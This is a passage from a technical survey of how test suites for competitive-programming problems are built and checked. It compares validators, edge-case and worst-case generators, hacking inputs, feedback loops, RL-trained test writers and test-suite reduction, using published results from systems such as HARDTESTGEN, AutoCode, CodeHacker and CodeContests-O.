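Wang and colleagues report that their model makes far fewer mistakes in validators than in generators. They divide the mistakes into two kinds. In the first, the model interprets the conditions correctly but writes faulty code, so the validator crashes or rejects valid inputs. The pipeline catches most of these by running the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which should all pass. If one fails, the model receives the input and the error message and corrects its code.

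In the second kind, the model leaves out a condition. Testing the validator on the sample inputs can't catch this, because the samples satisfy every condition. Even a validator that accepted any text would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic fix and that a small number of invalid inputs remain.

The validator they print as a demonstration has such a gap. The problem, *Color the Map Extreme*, asks for the smallest number of colors for a map on which neighboring countries must differ. An input can contain up to 35 maps, but the validator reads maps until the closing zero without counting them. An input with a thousand difficult maps would pass, and a correct program could exceed the eight-second time limit.

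The same validator does check that no two countries overlap, but the check is incomplete. It tests whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another and whether any borders cross. If a map contains the same square twice, neither happens, so the validator accepts two countries that cover exactly the same land.

All the released tests in CodeContests+ passed their validators. This is an improvement on 67.1%, but the tests could still violate conditions that the validators don't check. The generator may well violate those conditions, because a model that misread the statement once can do so again. If the generator and the validator each missed a given condition for 10% of problems, both would miss it for 1% of problems if their mistakes were independent, and for 10% if they always made the same mistake.

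### Choosing among several validators

AutoCode, Zhou and colleagues' system, tests validators on both valid and invalid inputs. For each problem, a language model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 *near-valid* ones, which are invalid but would become valid with a small change. The model then writes three validators, and AutoCode keeps the one that classifies the most of the 40 inputs correctly.

Near-valid inputs are useful because they test one condition at a time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of *Perpendicular Segments*, a problem in which a program reads three integers *X*, *Y* and *K* and must find two perpendicular segments, each at least *K* long, that fit in a box of width *X* and height *Y*. The problem statement guarantees that an answer exists. The input `4 4 5` is valid because the two diagonals of the box are √32 ≈ 5.66 long, but `4 4 6` is invalid because no segment of length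 6 fits in the box.

A validator that checks only the ranges of the three numbers accepts both inputs. To get the second one right, it needs some geometry. Of two perpendicular segments, one is at least as wide as it is high and the other at least as high as it is wide. The first therefore has a width of at least *K*/√2, which must fit into *X*, and the second has a height of at least *K*/√2, which must fit into *Y*. The diagonals of a square with side min(*X*, *Y*) reach this limit, so an answer exists exactly when

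*K*² ≤ 2 · min(*X*, *Y*)².

For *K* = 5 the inequality is 25 ≤ 32, which is true, and for *K* = 6 it is 36 ≤ 32, which is false. Writing the validator for this problem takes most of the reasoning needed to solve it.

The mix of 10 valid and 30 invalid inputs favors strict validators. One that rejects everything scores 30 out of 40, while one that accepts everything scores 10. Suppose one validator misses a condition tested by three of the near-valid inputs, and another wrongly rejects one valid input because it contains an edge case. The first scores 37 and the second 39, so the system keeps the second.

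The selection also relies on the model to label its own inputs. If the model overlooks a condition, it will not write a near-valid input for it, and all three validators may lack the check. Selection helps mainly when the model knows a condition but sometimes fails to implement it.

Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit of using tests to select validators and checkers on 720 recent Codeforces problems. The full system rejected 1.2% of correct programs. Without the selection tests, it rejected 1.3% or 1.4%, a difference within the 0.3-point margin of error. Improving the prompts mattered more. Without those improvements, the system rejected 2.9%. The experiment used GPT-5, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that selection mostly helps weaker models avoid logical errors. With a strong model, the first validator is probably good enough in most cases, and all three candidates often share the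 errors that remain.

### Validators that are too strict

A validator can also reject inputs that the problem statement allows. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes such an error in CodeContests+. In Codeforces problem 309C, each number *b*ⱼ in the input stands for a memory block of size 2 to the power *b*ⱼ. The statement allows *b*ⱼ = 0, but the validator requires *b*ⱼ ≥ 1, so it rejects every input that contains a block of size 1. A program that mishandles such blocks can therefore pass all the tests. *CodeHacker*'s corrected validator accepts *b*ⱼ = 0.

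Sending error reports to the model that revises the generator can make this mistake worse. If a generator correctly includes a block of size 1, the model receives a report that the value is out of range and changes the generator to avoid this edge case. No later test run will then contain it, however often the pipeline repeats the commands with new random seeds.

A validator that is too strict is also harder to detect from the results than one that is too lenient. If it is too lenient, correct programs start to fail, and a run on known-correct submissions reveals the problem. If it is too strict, every correct program still passes, and the only symptom is that a few more wrong programs pass too, which also happens when the generator misses an edge case. One simple safeguard would be to give the validator a valid input at each limit in the problem statement, such as the smallest and largest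 value of every variable, and investigate any it rejects. This works only if the model identifies the limits correctly, but it requires no past submissions, only the statement.

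## How do generators reach edge cases and worst cases?

A generator can produce only valid inputs and still let wrong programs pass, because random inputs are usually typical. In an example from He and colleagues, every edge of a rooted tree has a length, and a program must add up the distances from all *n* nodes to the root. A fast program starts at the root and finds each node's distance by adding the length of the connecting edge to its parent's distance, which takes *n* − 1 additions. A slow program walks from every node up to the root, edge by edge, so its number of steps is the sum of all the nodes' depths.

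In a chain, where each node has one child, the depths are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* − 1, and they add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Random trees are much shallower. If each new node attaches to a random earlier one, node *k* has an average depth of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*k* − 1), which grows only like the logarithm of *k*. For *n* = 100,000 the slow program needs roughly this much work:

| Tree | Average depth | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
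|---|---|---|---|
| Random, each new node attached to an earlier one | 11 | 1.1 million | 0.001 s |
| Random, all trees on numbered nodes equally likely | 400 | 40 million | 0.04 s |
| Chain | 50,000 | 5 billion | 5 s |

With a two-second time limit, the slow program passes on both kinds of random tree but fails on the chain. Random generation is an impractical way to get a chain, because even with ten nodes the first method produces one only once in 9! = 362,880 trees on average.

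More random inputs of the same kind therefore add little. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 63 faulty programs that language models had written for 41 recent Codeforces problems and that passed the sample tests. Ten random inputs exposed 32% of them and fifty exposed 45%. A coding agent that chose its own mix of edge cases, special structures and random generators exposed 73% with ten inputs and 95% with fifty. These percentages are relative because the 63 include only programs that at least one of the compared methods caught. The study also excluded programs whose only fault was being slow.

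### Boundary values and small inputs

The simplest way to reach edge cases is to test the limits in the problem statement directly. If *n* can be anything from 1 to 100,000, a uniform draw gives *n* = 1 on average once in 100,000 inputs, so a program that crashes on a single element will almost always pass. Extreme values also expose off-by-one errors, arrays one place too short, and *overflow*, which happens when a result is too large for the program's number type.

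Fu and colleagues prompt for corner cases by type of problem, such as an interval whose two ends coincide or a string without repeated letters. They also prompt for combinations, such as the largest *n* with a chain-shaped tree. The adversarial generators in *VeriContest* have separate modes for minimal and maximal sizes, boundary values, degenerate structures and inputs with many duplicates.

Some edge cases depend on how two input numbers relate. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* describes a program that AtCoder accepted even though it allocates a table of *n* entries, numbered 0 to *n* − 1, and writes to entry *k* + 1. It crashes on the input `3 2 2`, where *k* has its largest permitted value, *n* − 1. A generator that draws *k* independently picks this value with probability about 1/*n*, so it rarely finds the bug when *n* is large.

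Many other mistakes show up on very small inputs, and a generator can list every such input. There are only 2,046 strings of one to ten letters over the alphabet {a, b}, and they all fit in one or two files if the contest format allows many cases per file. Another program from the same audit looks for the longest piece of a string that occurs twice without overlap. It fails to record a match of length one that involves the first letter, so it prints 0 instead of 1 for `aa`. On a long random string, a longer match elsewhere hides the error.

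In all, the audit found 589 accepted programs that one agent's inputs proved wrong. A language model sorted them by type of bug, and the most common labels were a missing special case (97), a greedy algorithm that doesn't always work (73), an off-by-one error (64) and overflow (62). The labels are only a rough guide, because a second model agreed with the first on 43% of a sample.

### Inputs for every possible answer

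Many problems have only a few possible answers, and random inputs may almost always produce the same one. HARDTESTGEN's prompt gives the example of two tables of zeros and ones. Each operation flips the four corner cells of a rectangle in the first table, and the program must decide whether repeated operations can turn the first table into the second.

Each operation changes either zero or two cells in each row and column, so the answer is "Yes" exactly when the tables differ in an even number of cells in every row and column. For two random tables with *r* rows and *c* columns, this happens with probability 1/2^(*r* + *c* − 1), or 1 in 524,288 for ten-by-ten tables. A program that always prints "No" would therefore pass almost any suite of random tests.

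HARDTESTGEN handles such problems with stratified generators, one for each possible answer, and runs each ten times. The "Yes" generator applies random operations to the first table and uses the result as the second. The "No" generator does the same, then flips one more cell.

This construction can miss wrong programs, such as one that checks only whether the *total* number of differing cells is even. The total is even in every "Yes" input, and the extra flip makes it odd in every "No" input, so the program answers all twenty correctly. A random pair of tables would expose the mistake half the time, but HARDTESTGEN omits its range-based inputs whenever it uses stratified ones. The ten small inputs that the model writes directly might still catch it. Keeping a few random inputs alongside the stratified ones would be an easy safeguard.

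### Inputs aimed at imagined mistakes

A *hacking input* targets a particular wrong or slow program. The program doesn't have to exist yet, since a language model can guess what mistakes people will make. A single prompt produces all of HARDTESTGEN's inputs:

| Type | What the model writes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ten inputs similar to the samples | |
| Range-based | A function that returns a random input within the limits | 20 |
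| Stratified, in place of range-based | One function for each category of answer | 10 each |
| Hacking | Descriptions of flawed solutions, the situations in which each fails, and one function for each situation | 10 each |

The instructions rule out hacking inputs that are merely as large as possible, because the range-based generator already covers size. In one example, a program must determine whether a number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "Yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2, so the hacking generator always prints 2.

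Another example is a program that repeatedly deletes pairs of equal neighboring letters from a string. A naive version scans the string, deletes every such pair, and starts again. A string like `aabbcc` disappears in a single scan, although it looks difficult. Each scan of `abccba` deletes only the middle pair, so a mirrored string of 100,000 letters can take 50,000 scans and 2.5 billion steps.

He and colleagues also publish the generators that GPT-4o wrote for Codeforces problem 1141A. The input is two numbers *n* and *m* of at most 500 million, and the program must find how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn *n* into *m*, or print −1 if this is impossible. The generators have weaknesses that are easy to miss:

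- The one for possible cases draws *n* up to 100 million and multiplies it up to 20 times. It stops only after the result has passed the limit, and then prints that result. About 88% of its inputs are therefore too large, and once a validator removes them, ten runs leave about one.
- The one for impossible cases only produces pairs in which *m* is not a multiple of *n*. It never tests a pair such as 1 and 5, where *m* is a multiple but 2 and 3 are not enough.

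Suppose a candidate divides *m* by *n* and counts the factors of 2 and 3, but does not check whether any other factor remains. It passes the stratified inputs and all ten direct ones, but fails on input from a hacking generator that draws *n* from 1 to 5 and *m* from 400 to 500 million. GPT-4o wrote that generator to slow down a recursive search that tries both multiplications at every step. Starting from 1, the search visits roughly ten million numbers, which takes seconds in Python but only a fraction of a second in C++. The input is more useful here for catching the missing check, a mistake GPT-4o had not listed.

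### Structures that cause time-outs

Large random inputs are enough to expose a slow program when its running time depends only on input size. In AtCoder problem ABC117C, a program must add up the products of all pairs among up to 200,000 numbers. A candidate program from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B loops over every pair, which can mean 20 billion of them. It passed HARDTESTGEN's small direct inputs but failed on the range-based ones.

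To expose a slow solution to problem ABC139C, a test input must be both large and suitably ordered. The input gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row, and the program must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. One candidate solution, written by Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model, tries every starting square. With random heights, a walk soon meets a higher square, so the program makes about 1.7 comparisons per start, or 172,000 in total. With steadily falling heights, it makes five billion. Only a hacking generator that printed a decreasing sequence made this program time out.

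Tests that execute every line of a program can still miss edge cases and worst cases. He et al. compared HARDTESTGEN with SymPrompt, which guides a language model toward tests that follow different paths through the code. Of 163 programs written by GPT-4o, 36 were too slow. HARDTESTGEN's tests caught all 36, while SymPrompt's caught none. On one problem that allows trees of up to 100,000 nodes, the largest tree in SymPrompt's tests had eight nodes.

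He et al. also mention Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which takes the most steps on consecutive Fibonacci numbers. For numbers below a billion, the worst case takes 42 divisions and a random pair takes about 18, so the gain over large random inputs is modest. A special structure is worth the effort mainly when it changes how the work grows with input size, as a chain does.

Finding that structure can be hard for a model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, found that models asked for slow inputs mostly wrote generators for long ones. Their tool, WEDGE, breaks the task into smaller steps:

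1. Run a correct solution on existing inputs and pick two similar ones with very different running times.
2. Have a model compare how often each line ran and write a condition that should hold in slow cases, such as "the list is in descending order here".
3. Insert the condition into the program as a branch, and let a fuzzer that rewards new branches search for inputs that reach it.

Programs executed 54% more instructions on WEDGE's inputs than on those from the directly requested generators, though the median gain was 25%. The method requires an hour of fuzzing per solution. Because it tailors inputs to the solutions it analyzes, it may miss a candidate that is slow for some other reason.

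*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) reports that model-written generators sometimes ran out of memory while building the largest inputs, and that models sometimes produced no usable tests for problems with highly constrained structures. Inputs that are too demanding also reject correct programs. On the tree problem above, HARDTESTGEN's tests rejected three slow programs and the one correct program. He and colleagues suggest using slightly smaller inputs or running the tests on processors that match the contest site's.

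### Why slow programs matter more for models

Wrong programs written by models are about twice as likely to fail by timing out as those written by human contestants. He et al. attribute the difference to skill, since weaker programmers more often find a correct but inefficient method. Selection may also contribute, because a contestant who sees that a program will be too slow can decide not to submit it, whereas every program sampled from a model counts.

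The difference greatly affects the reward. Suppose a model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, and the suite catches every error except slowness. If 30% of the wrong programs are only too slow, as was true for the models, the suite accepts those 24 along with the 20 correct ones, and precision is 45%. At the human rate of 14.9%, it accepts 12 wrong programs, and precision is 63%.

The next generation of models still wrote slow code. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Qwen3-32B solved 70.0% of the problems in one benchmark, but only 43.5% when its solution also had to match the best known growth rate. The original CodeContests tests rarely separate fast solutions from slow ones. In the same study, the running times of correct human solutions differed enough to rank them on at most 3.8% of problems with those tests, and on 48.2% with generated large inputs.

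### How much each kind of input adds

He and colleagues measured precision while adding one kind of input after another:

| Programs by | Direct inputs only (%) | With range-based or stratified (%) | With hacking inputs too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4 | 64.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1 | 73.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Human contestants | 62.7 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

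Recall fell by less than two points in every row. Range-based and stratified inputs helped everywhere, but hacking inputs made a large difference only for the two Qwen models.

Even there, the 7B model's 14.5-point average gain from hacking inputs depends heavily on one group of 150 problems. The average gives equal weight to four levels of difficulty, and nearly three quarters of the gain comes from the second level. At that level, precision rose from 40.7% to 93.3% on Codeforces problems but stayed at 97.6% on AtCoder problems.

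Zhou and colleagues' AutoCode uses three families of inputs. The first lists all small cases. The second combines large random inputs with extreme values and with inputs designed to defeat common greedy methods and hash tables. The third contains structures meant to cause time-outs. A validator filters the results. The system then removes duplicates, groups the remaining inputs by size, structure and difficulty, balances the groups and draws the final suite from them.

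Balancing the types of input matters because small cases are numerous. There are 5,913 ways to order up to seven numbers. If a generator added 50 random inputs and 20 time-out inputs to these, a suite of 50 tests drawn uniformly from the pool would have a 15% chance of containing any time-out input.

Zhou and colleagues then removed one family at a time and compared the verdicts with the official ones:

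| Suite | Verdicts that agree (%) | Wrong programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| Without small cases | 98.4 | 1.7 |
| Without random and extreme inputs | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| Without time-out structures | 98.6 | 1.4 |

No removal lowered agreement by more than 0.3 points, and the effect of the time-out family is within the margin of error of about 0.2 points.

Much of the contrast with HARDTESTGEN comes from whether the experiment adds families of inputs or removes them. If three families each catch 90% of wrong programs independently, adding a second family to the first catches another 9% of wrong programs, but removing one of the three loses only 0.9%, because the other two catch most of the same mistakes. AutoCode's families also overlap by design, since the second already contains large inputs and some hacking inputs, whereas HARDTESTGEN's experiment started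 with no input longer than 300 characters.

The measures also differ, because agreement includes the easy rejections that precision leaves out. A quarter of the programs in AutoCode's test were correct, so removing the small cases would lower precision from about 96% to 95%. That loss is small, but it is more than three times the drop in agreement.

The two experiments also used different models to write the inputs, GPT-5 for AutoCode and GPT-4o for HARDTESTGEN. A stronger model may include edge cases even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, and neither experiment separates this effect from the others. Measuring how much the special families still add would require running both kinds of ablation on the same programs, with the same model writing the inputs.

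## Can a generator learn from the wrong programs it misses?

A prompt for hacking inputs relies on a model's guesses about what people get wrong. Contest archives contain the actual mistakes, often hundreds of rejected submissions per problem. A pipeline can run those submissions on its current inputs, find the wrong programs that pass, and revise the generator to catch them. It must also run known-correct programs, because invalid inputs raise the number of rejections too.

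The slow program that walks from every node of a tree to the root passes if the generator prints only random trees. A model given this program and the generator can add an option that attaches each node to the previous one, and a command that prints a chain of 100,000 nodes. In the next round, the slow program times out and fast ones still pass, so the chain stays in the suite.

### Revising the generator in rounds

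Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, applied this loop to 11,682 contest problems, with GPT-5 making the revisions. They started from the generators in CodeContests+ to save the cost of writing new ones. Each problem has on average 309 correct and 594 wrong submissions. A round has four steps:

1. Run every command and compute the expected outputs with the reference solution.
2. Run the correct and wrong submissions on these tests.
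3. Give the model the generator, the commands, the correct submissions that failed, the wrong ones that passed, and any error messages.
4. Apply the model's edits to the generator, drop the commands it rejects and add its new ones.

Each edit specifies a fragment of the generator to find and a fragment to replace it with. If the first fragment doesn't match the code exactly, the pipeline skips the edit. The prompt also lists typical errors, such as calling a `shuffle` function that testlib's random number generator doesn't have. To keep the conversation short, the pipeline replaces the conversation history after each round with the problem statement and the latest generator.

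The loop stops when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three rounds. Over the three rounds, the average share of correct programs accepted rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the average share of wrong programs rejected rose by 1.5. Almost all of the gain in acceptance came in round one, so the model seems to have repaired faulty tests before it found many new bugs. Average acceptance stayed below 95%, so some problems went through all three rounds without reaching the target.

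The 90% target is a share of wrong programs, not of distinct bugs. With 594 wrong submissions, the loop can stop while 59 still pass, even if those 59 are the only ones with a particular mistake.

The loop can also discard good tests. The prompt asks the model to replace any command whose input makes a correct program fail, which is right when the input is invalid. But a correct recursive program may crash on a long chain only because the test machine allows less stack memory than the contest site. Replacing the command would remove the test that caught the slow program. A missing checker can cause the same loss, so the model writes and revises a checker along with the generator.

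### What human hackers find

Codeforces contestants do this kind of work by hand. During a contest, they can try to hack a rival's program that has passed the initial tests by submitting an input to break it. They gain points if the program fails on that input and lose points if it doesn't. In *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen collected 288,617 successful hacking inputs for 5,578 problems, about 52 per problem.

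About four in ten of roughly a million hack attempts succeeded. Three quarters of the successful hacks made the program print a wrong answer, and just over a fifth made it time out. Around 15% of all attempts used an invalid input, so even people who know a problem well enough to attack other solutions often break its precondition.

The collection has two large gaps. Hort and Moonen had to leave out 104,765 successful hacks, more than a quarter of the total, because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs. The omitted inputs are probably the ones that made slow programs time out, in which case the dataset covers wrong answers better than slowness. Hort and Moonen also found source code for only 2,196 of the hacked programs, so most of the inputs show that some program failed but not what its mistake was.

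### Attacking one program at a time

*CodeHacker* automates hacking. A language model receives a problem and a wrong program that passes the CodeContests+ tests, and tries to write an input that makes the program fail. The attack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it, and the wrong program fails.

A lax validator or a faulty checker would let attacks succeed against correct programs too, so the system first calibrates both. The model tries to write an invalid input that the validator accepts and an unusual valid input that the validator rejects. If either attempt works, the model rewrites the validator using that input as a guide. Calibration ends after a set number of consecutive failed attempts. The original validator for Codeforces problem 177C2 was too lax. The problem allows 2,000 people and at most 100,000 friendships between them, but the validator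 accepted up to 1,999,000, one for every possible pair, and a correct program might time out on that many.

The model tests the checker with wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that differ from the reference solution's. In one problem, a program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits, separated by hyphens. The original checker overlooks a trailing hyphen, so it accepts `12-34-` for the number 1234. Because the model could mislabel its own outputs, the system uses only small inputs for this step, and a second model reviews the reasoning. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems in which checking an input or output requires a difficult algorithm of its own.

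During the attack itself, the model can run the target program on small inputs to test a suspicion. It can also use Python to calculate, for example, how many steps the worst case takes or whether a value exceeds 64 bits. The system then draws on three kinds of input:

- Stress inputs have the maximum size or an extreme structure, such as a graph with every possible edge.
- Targeted inputs exploit the weakness that the analysis found. If one fails, the model can revise it.
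- Collision inputs defeat programs that compare strings by a hash, a number computed from each string.

A program that compares hashes goes wrong when two different strings have the same one. If the hash can take *M* values, then *n* random strings form about *n*²/2 pairs, each of which collides with probability 1/*M*. The chance of at least one collision is about

1 − e^(−*n*²/(2*M*)).

For *M* = 10⁹, about 37,000 strings give an even chance of a collision. When *M* is too large for this, the system uses lattice reduction, a method from number theory, to construct a collision directly. Only about 0.4% of the target programs used such hashes, but the collision inputs broke all of them.

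DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the target programs with its reasoning mode on and 23.8% with it off. Removing individual components had a smaller effect. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4% with all of them, 49.9% without the analysis step, 50.1% without stress inputs and 46.6% without the chance to revise failed attempts.

### Inventing the wrong programs

A newly written problem has no archive of submissions from which to take wrong programs. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) creates training problems by recombining elements of existing ones, so it has a language model write the wrong programs too. For each problem, the model writes several *near misses*, solutions that ignore an edge case or make a false assumption. The *near-miss rate* is the share of these that pass the current tests. The model is given the near misses that pass and rewrites the generator, and this repeats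 until the rate settles or falls below a threshold.

On 5,000 problems, this step raised the average number of tests from 14.75 to 34.78 and a test-quality score from 72.91 to 81.36. A language model assigns the score by judging how varied the tests are and how well they cover boundaries. The score doesn't measure how many wrong programs the tests catch.

Nobody has confirmed that the near misses are wrong. If the model leaves out a check for an empty list in a problem that guarantees a non-empty one, the program is still correct, and only an invalid input can break it. A loop that tries to reduce the near-miss rate to zero then pushes the generator toward invalid inputs. A model also writes the reference solution. When Zheng and colleagues tested 160 such solutions on existing problems, 90.6% passed the true tests, so roughly one reference solution in ten may supply wrong expected outputs.

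### Training a model to write counterexamples

All the loops so far change the generator and leave the model as it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, instead train the model to write tests that expose wrong programs. The model learns two tasks together, writing programs as a solver and testing them as a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a program, then writes one test, an input *I* and its expected output *O*. It writes both directly, so it must predict the correct output without running the reference solution.

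The reward for a test changes during training:

| Stage | The test earns 1 if |
|---|---|
| 1 | the reference solution prints *O* on *I* |
| 2 | the reference solution prints *O* on *I*, and the given wrong program does not |

In both stages, a copy of an example from the problem statement earns no reward. In stage 2, a crash or a time-out also counts as a failure of the wrong program. The wrong programs come from the solver's recent attempts, so the verifier trains on the mistakes the model currently makes.

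In one example, the input lists scores from a football match in order, and a program must find the greatest number of times the match could have been level. The model wrote a test with the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3. The match can be level four times, at 0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3. The wrong program printed 5 because it counted 2:2 twice, as the end of one interval and as the start of the next.

Xu and colleagues start with agreement, which they call soundness, because an untrained model almost always gets zero reward in stage 2. They train with GRPO on groups of 16 answers, and a group yields no gradient if all 16 fail. If a test has a 1% chance of earning the reward, that happens in 85% of groups. At 10%, it happens in 19%. Stage 1 has an easier goal, and training moves to stage 2 once about 75% of the model's tests agree with the reference solution. That took 200 steps for a model with 1.5 billion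 parameters and 40 for one with 7 billion.

Neither stage uses a validator, so a test with an invalid input can also earn the reward. A developer would need to add one before using such tests to reward a solver. Xu and colleagues rewarded the solver with the dataset's existing tests and used the model's own tests only afterwards, to choose among its programs.

For this selection, the model writes 16 programs and one test for each, and the program that passes the most tests is selected. On TACO problems, selection raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solve rate by 0.2 percentage points before any training, 0.8 after training on programs alone, 7.5 after training on tests alone, and 8.2 after training on both. Learning to write programs evidently did little to improve the model's tests.

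Adding the stage 2 reward also made the model's tests more useful for choosing between programs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues discarded programs that failed one public test, then used the model's own tests to select among the rest. This improved on the public test alone by 0.9 points after training with only the stage 1 reward, and by 3.1 points after training with both.

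The study also derives a limit on the chance of selecting a wrong program. Let *α* be the share of tests whose expected output is wrong, and *δ* the share that correctly expose a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. With *N* programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests on valid inputs, the chance is at most

(*N* − 1) · e^(−*K*(*δ* − *α*)²/2).

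Stage 1 lowers *α* and stage 2 raises *δ*, and both changes lower the limit. But at the scale of the experiment, the limit is too high to be useful. With *N* = 16, *α* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.5, sixteen tests give a limit of about 4.2, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. It takes 72 tests to bring the limit below 5%.

### Choosing which inputs to keep

Every input that a loop adds requires another run of each candidate program. Many inputs expose the same mistakes, so a developer can often remove most of them. Choosing which to keep is a *set cover* problem, where the goal is to find a small set of tests that together meet every requirement the full suite meets. An exact answer can take too long to compute, so researchers use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the test that meets the most remaining requirements.

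Liu and colleagues shrank HumanEval+ by requiring each reduced suite to reach the same branches of the reference solution, catch the same artificial bugs, and reject the same wrong programs written by language models as the full suite. They made the artificial bugs through small changes to the reference solution, such as turning `<` into `≤`. This cut the average suite 47-fold, to 16.1 tests, with nearly the same verdicts.

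A small example shows how such a reduction works. A program must return the largest number in a non-empty list. In the table, 1 means a wrong program fails the test and 0 means it passes.

| Wrong program | `[-7]` | `[1, 2]` | `[2, 1]` | `[9, 10]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts from 0 instead of the first number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: stops one number too early | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: makes both of these mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
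| D: returns the last number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three tests catch two programs each, so the greedy method can begin with any of them. If it picks `[1, 2]`, programs A and D remain. It then needs `[-7]` to catch A and `[2, 1]` to catch D. The test `[9, 10]` catches the same programs as `[1, 2]`, so the method drops it.

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* analyzes such tables with linear algebra. The *rank* of a table is the largest number of rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Here the rank is 3, because row C is the sum of rows A and B. Every table has as many independent columns as independent rows, so a suite needs no more tests than the rank. In this table, 3 columns are independent and every other column is a sum of multiples of those 3. A program with only zeros in those columns therefore has only zeros in its whole row, so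 any program that fails a test in the full suite also fails at least one of those 3 tests.

The rank is only an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program. The study includes a table of rank 3 in which two tests catch all four wrong programs. The third test only helps tell different mistakes apart.

The study uses rank mainly to choose wrong programs for judging test generators. It keeps as many programs as the rank, all with independent rows. Which set it keeps matters. For example, programs A, C and D have independent rows, but the tests `[-7]` and `[2, 1]` catch all three and miss B. The study therefore looks for the set with the least overlap, where the overlap of two programs is the number of tests both programs fail divided by the number at least one fails. A, B and D have no overlap, and any tests from the table that catch these three also catch C.

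Before this selection, the researchers removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, since almost any test suite catches those. They ended up with 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions they had collected. The best combination of model and method, Claude 4 with HARDTESTGEN's approach, caught 63.0% of them. The selected programs are much harder to catch than the average wrong contest submission. On a sample of 100 problems, one method's tests caught nearly all the wrong submissions in the unfiltered collection but only a little over half of the selected ones.

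### Do the inputs catch new wrong programs?

A suite built around known wrong programs may miss others. Suppose a new program for the largest-number problem compares the numbers as text. It handles `[-7]`, `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` correctly but returns 9 for `[9, 10]`, because the character 9 comes after the character 1. The greedy method dropped `[9, 10]`, the only test that would have caught this error.

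Liu and colleagues guarded against this when they measured their reduced suite, by scoring each model on tests selected using only other models' wrong programs. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, offer similar evidence for programs in Lean, a language that also checks mathematical proofs. They had a model write faulty programs and greedily chose tests that caught them. For a sorting problem, the input `[0, -1, -2, -3, -4]` caught six of seven. The seventh reversed the list, which happens to sort this one. Bai and colleagues then tested new programs by eight models, seven of which had not written any of the faulty programs. The reduced suite gave similar scores to the full one, with 52 tests per problem instead of 370. It was larger than the bare minimum because they used the remaining budget for further tests that caught many faulty programs. These extra tests can also catch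 mistakes that no known program contains.

These checks concern the choice of tests from a larger suite. There is less evidence for generators that learn from feedback. On 1,000 problems that need special checkers, *CodeHacker* raised the share of wrong submissions rejected from 84.0% to 96.1%, but its attacks had targeted the submissions that the first suite missed. Programs that language models wrote for the same benchmark give a better indication. *CodeHacker*'s inputs lowered the models' pass@1 by 1.7 to 3.5 points. They rejected about 2% of the programs from DeepSeek V3.2 that had passed, and about 7% of those from Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Acceptance of correct human submissions fell by only 0.2 points on the problems with special checkers, so most of these rejections are probably justified. The inputs catch new mistakes, but the experiment can't show how many they still miss.

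Xu and colleagues tested their trained verifier on other models' programs for contest problems published after the training data. The verifier's tests selected better programs than the tests those models wrote themselves. This is the clearest sign that a test writer can learn something general about mistakes, but the experiment measured how well the tests choose among eight programs, not how accurate they are as a reward.

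Cai and colleagues scored their suites on the same pool of submissions that had supplied the feedback, and report no separate test set. Holding back a random half of each problem's wrong submissions would be a weak check, because most of them would repeat mistakes from the other half. A stricter check would hold back every program that fails a particular combination of tests, or score the suite on programs written by a model that supplied no feedback. The gain in doubt is fairly small, since the three rounds of feedback raised the rejection rate by only 1.5 points, from 89.4%.

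## How accurately do the strengthened test suites judge programs?

Several teams have run their test suites on large collections of programs with known verdicts, and their results disagree, sometimes widely. For example, the tests in CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset, accept between 54% and 99% of correct programs, depending on who measured it and how.

### The main evaluations

HardTests, in the second row, is the dataset of 26,600 problems that He and colleagues built with HARDTESTGEN.

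| Suite | Programs judged | Source of the true verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ (Wang and colleagues) | 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems | Labels in CodeContests | Almost twice as many problems as CodeContests on which TPR and TNR both exceed a threshold |
| HardTests (He and colleagues) | Up to 37,590 programs by three language models for 1,253 problems; 8,000 human submissions to 800 problems | Official AtCoder tests; Codeforces verdicts | Precision 79–93% and recall 92–96%, against 52–85% and 86–90% for CodeContests |
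| AutoCode (Zhou and colleagues) | 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems, half of them correct | Labels in CodeContests | 91.1% of verdicts agree, against 72.9–81.0% for four earlier datasets |
| CodeContests-O (Cai and colleagues) | About 11 million human submissions to 11,682 problems | Labels in CodeContests | TPR 89.35%, TNR 90.30% |

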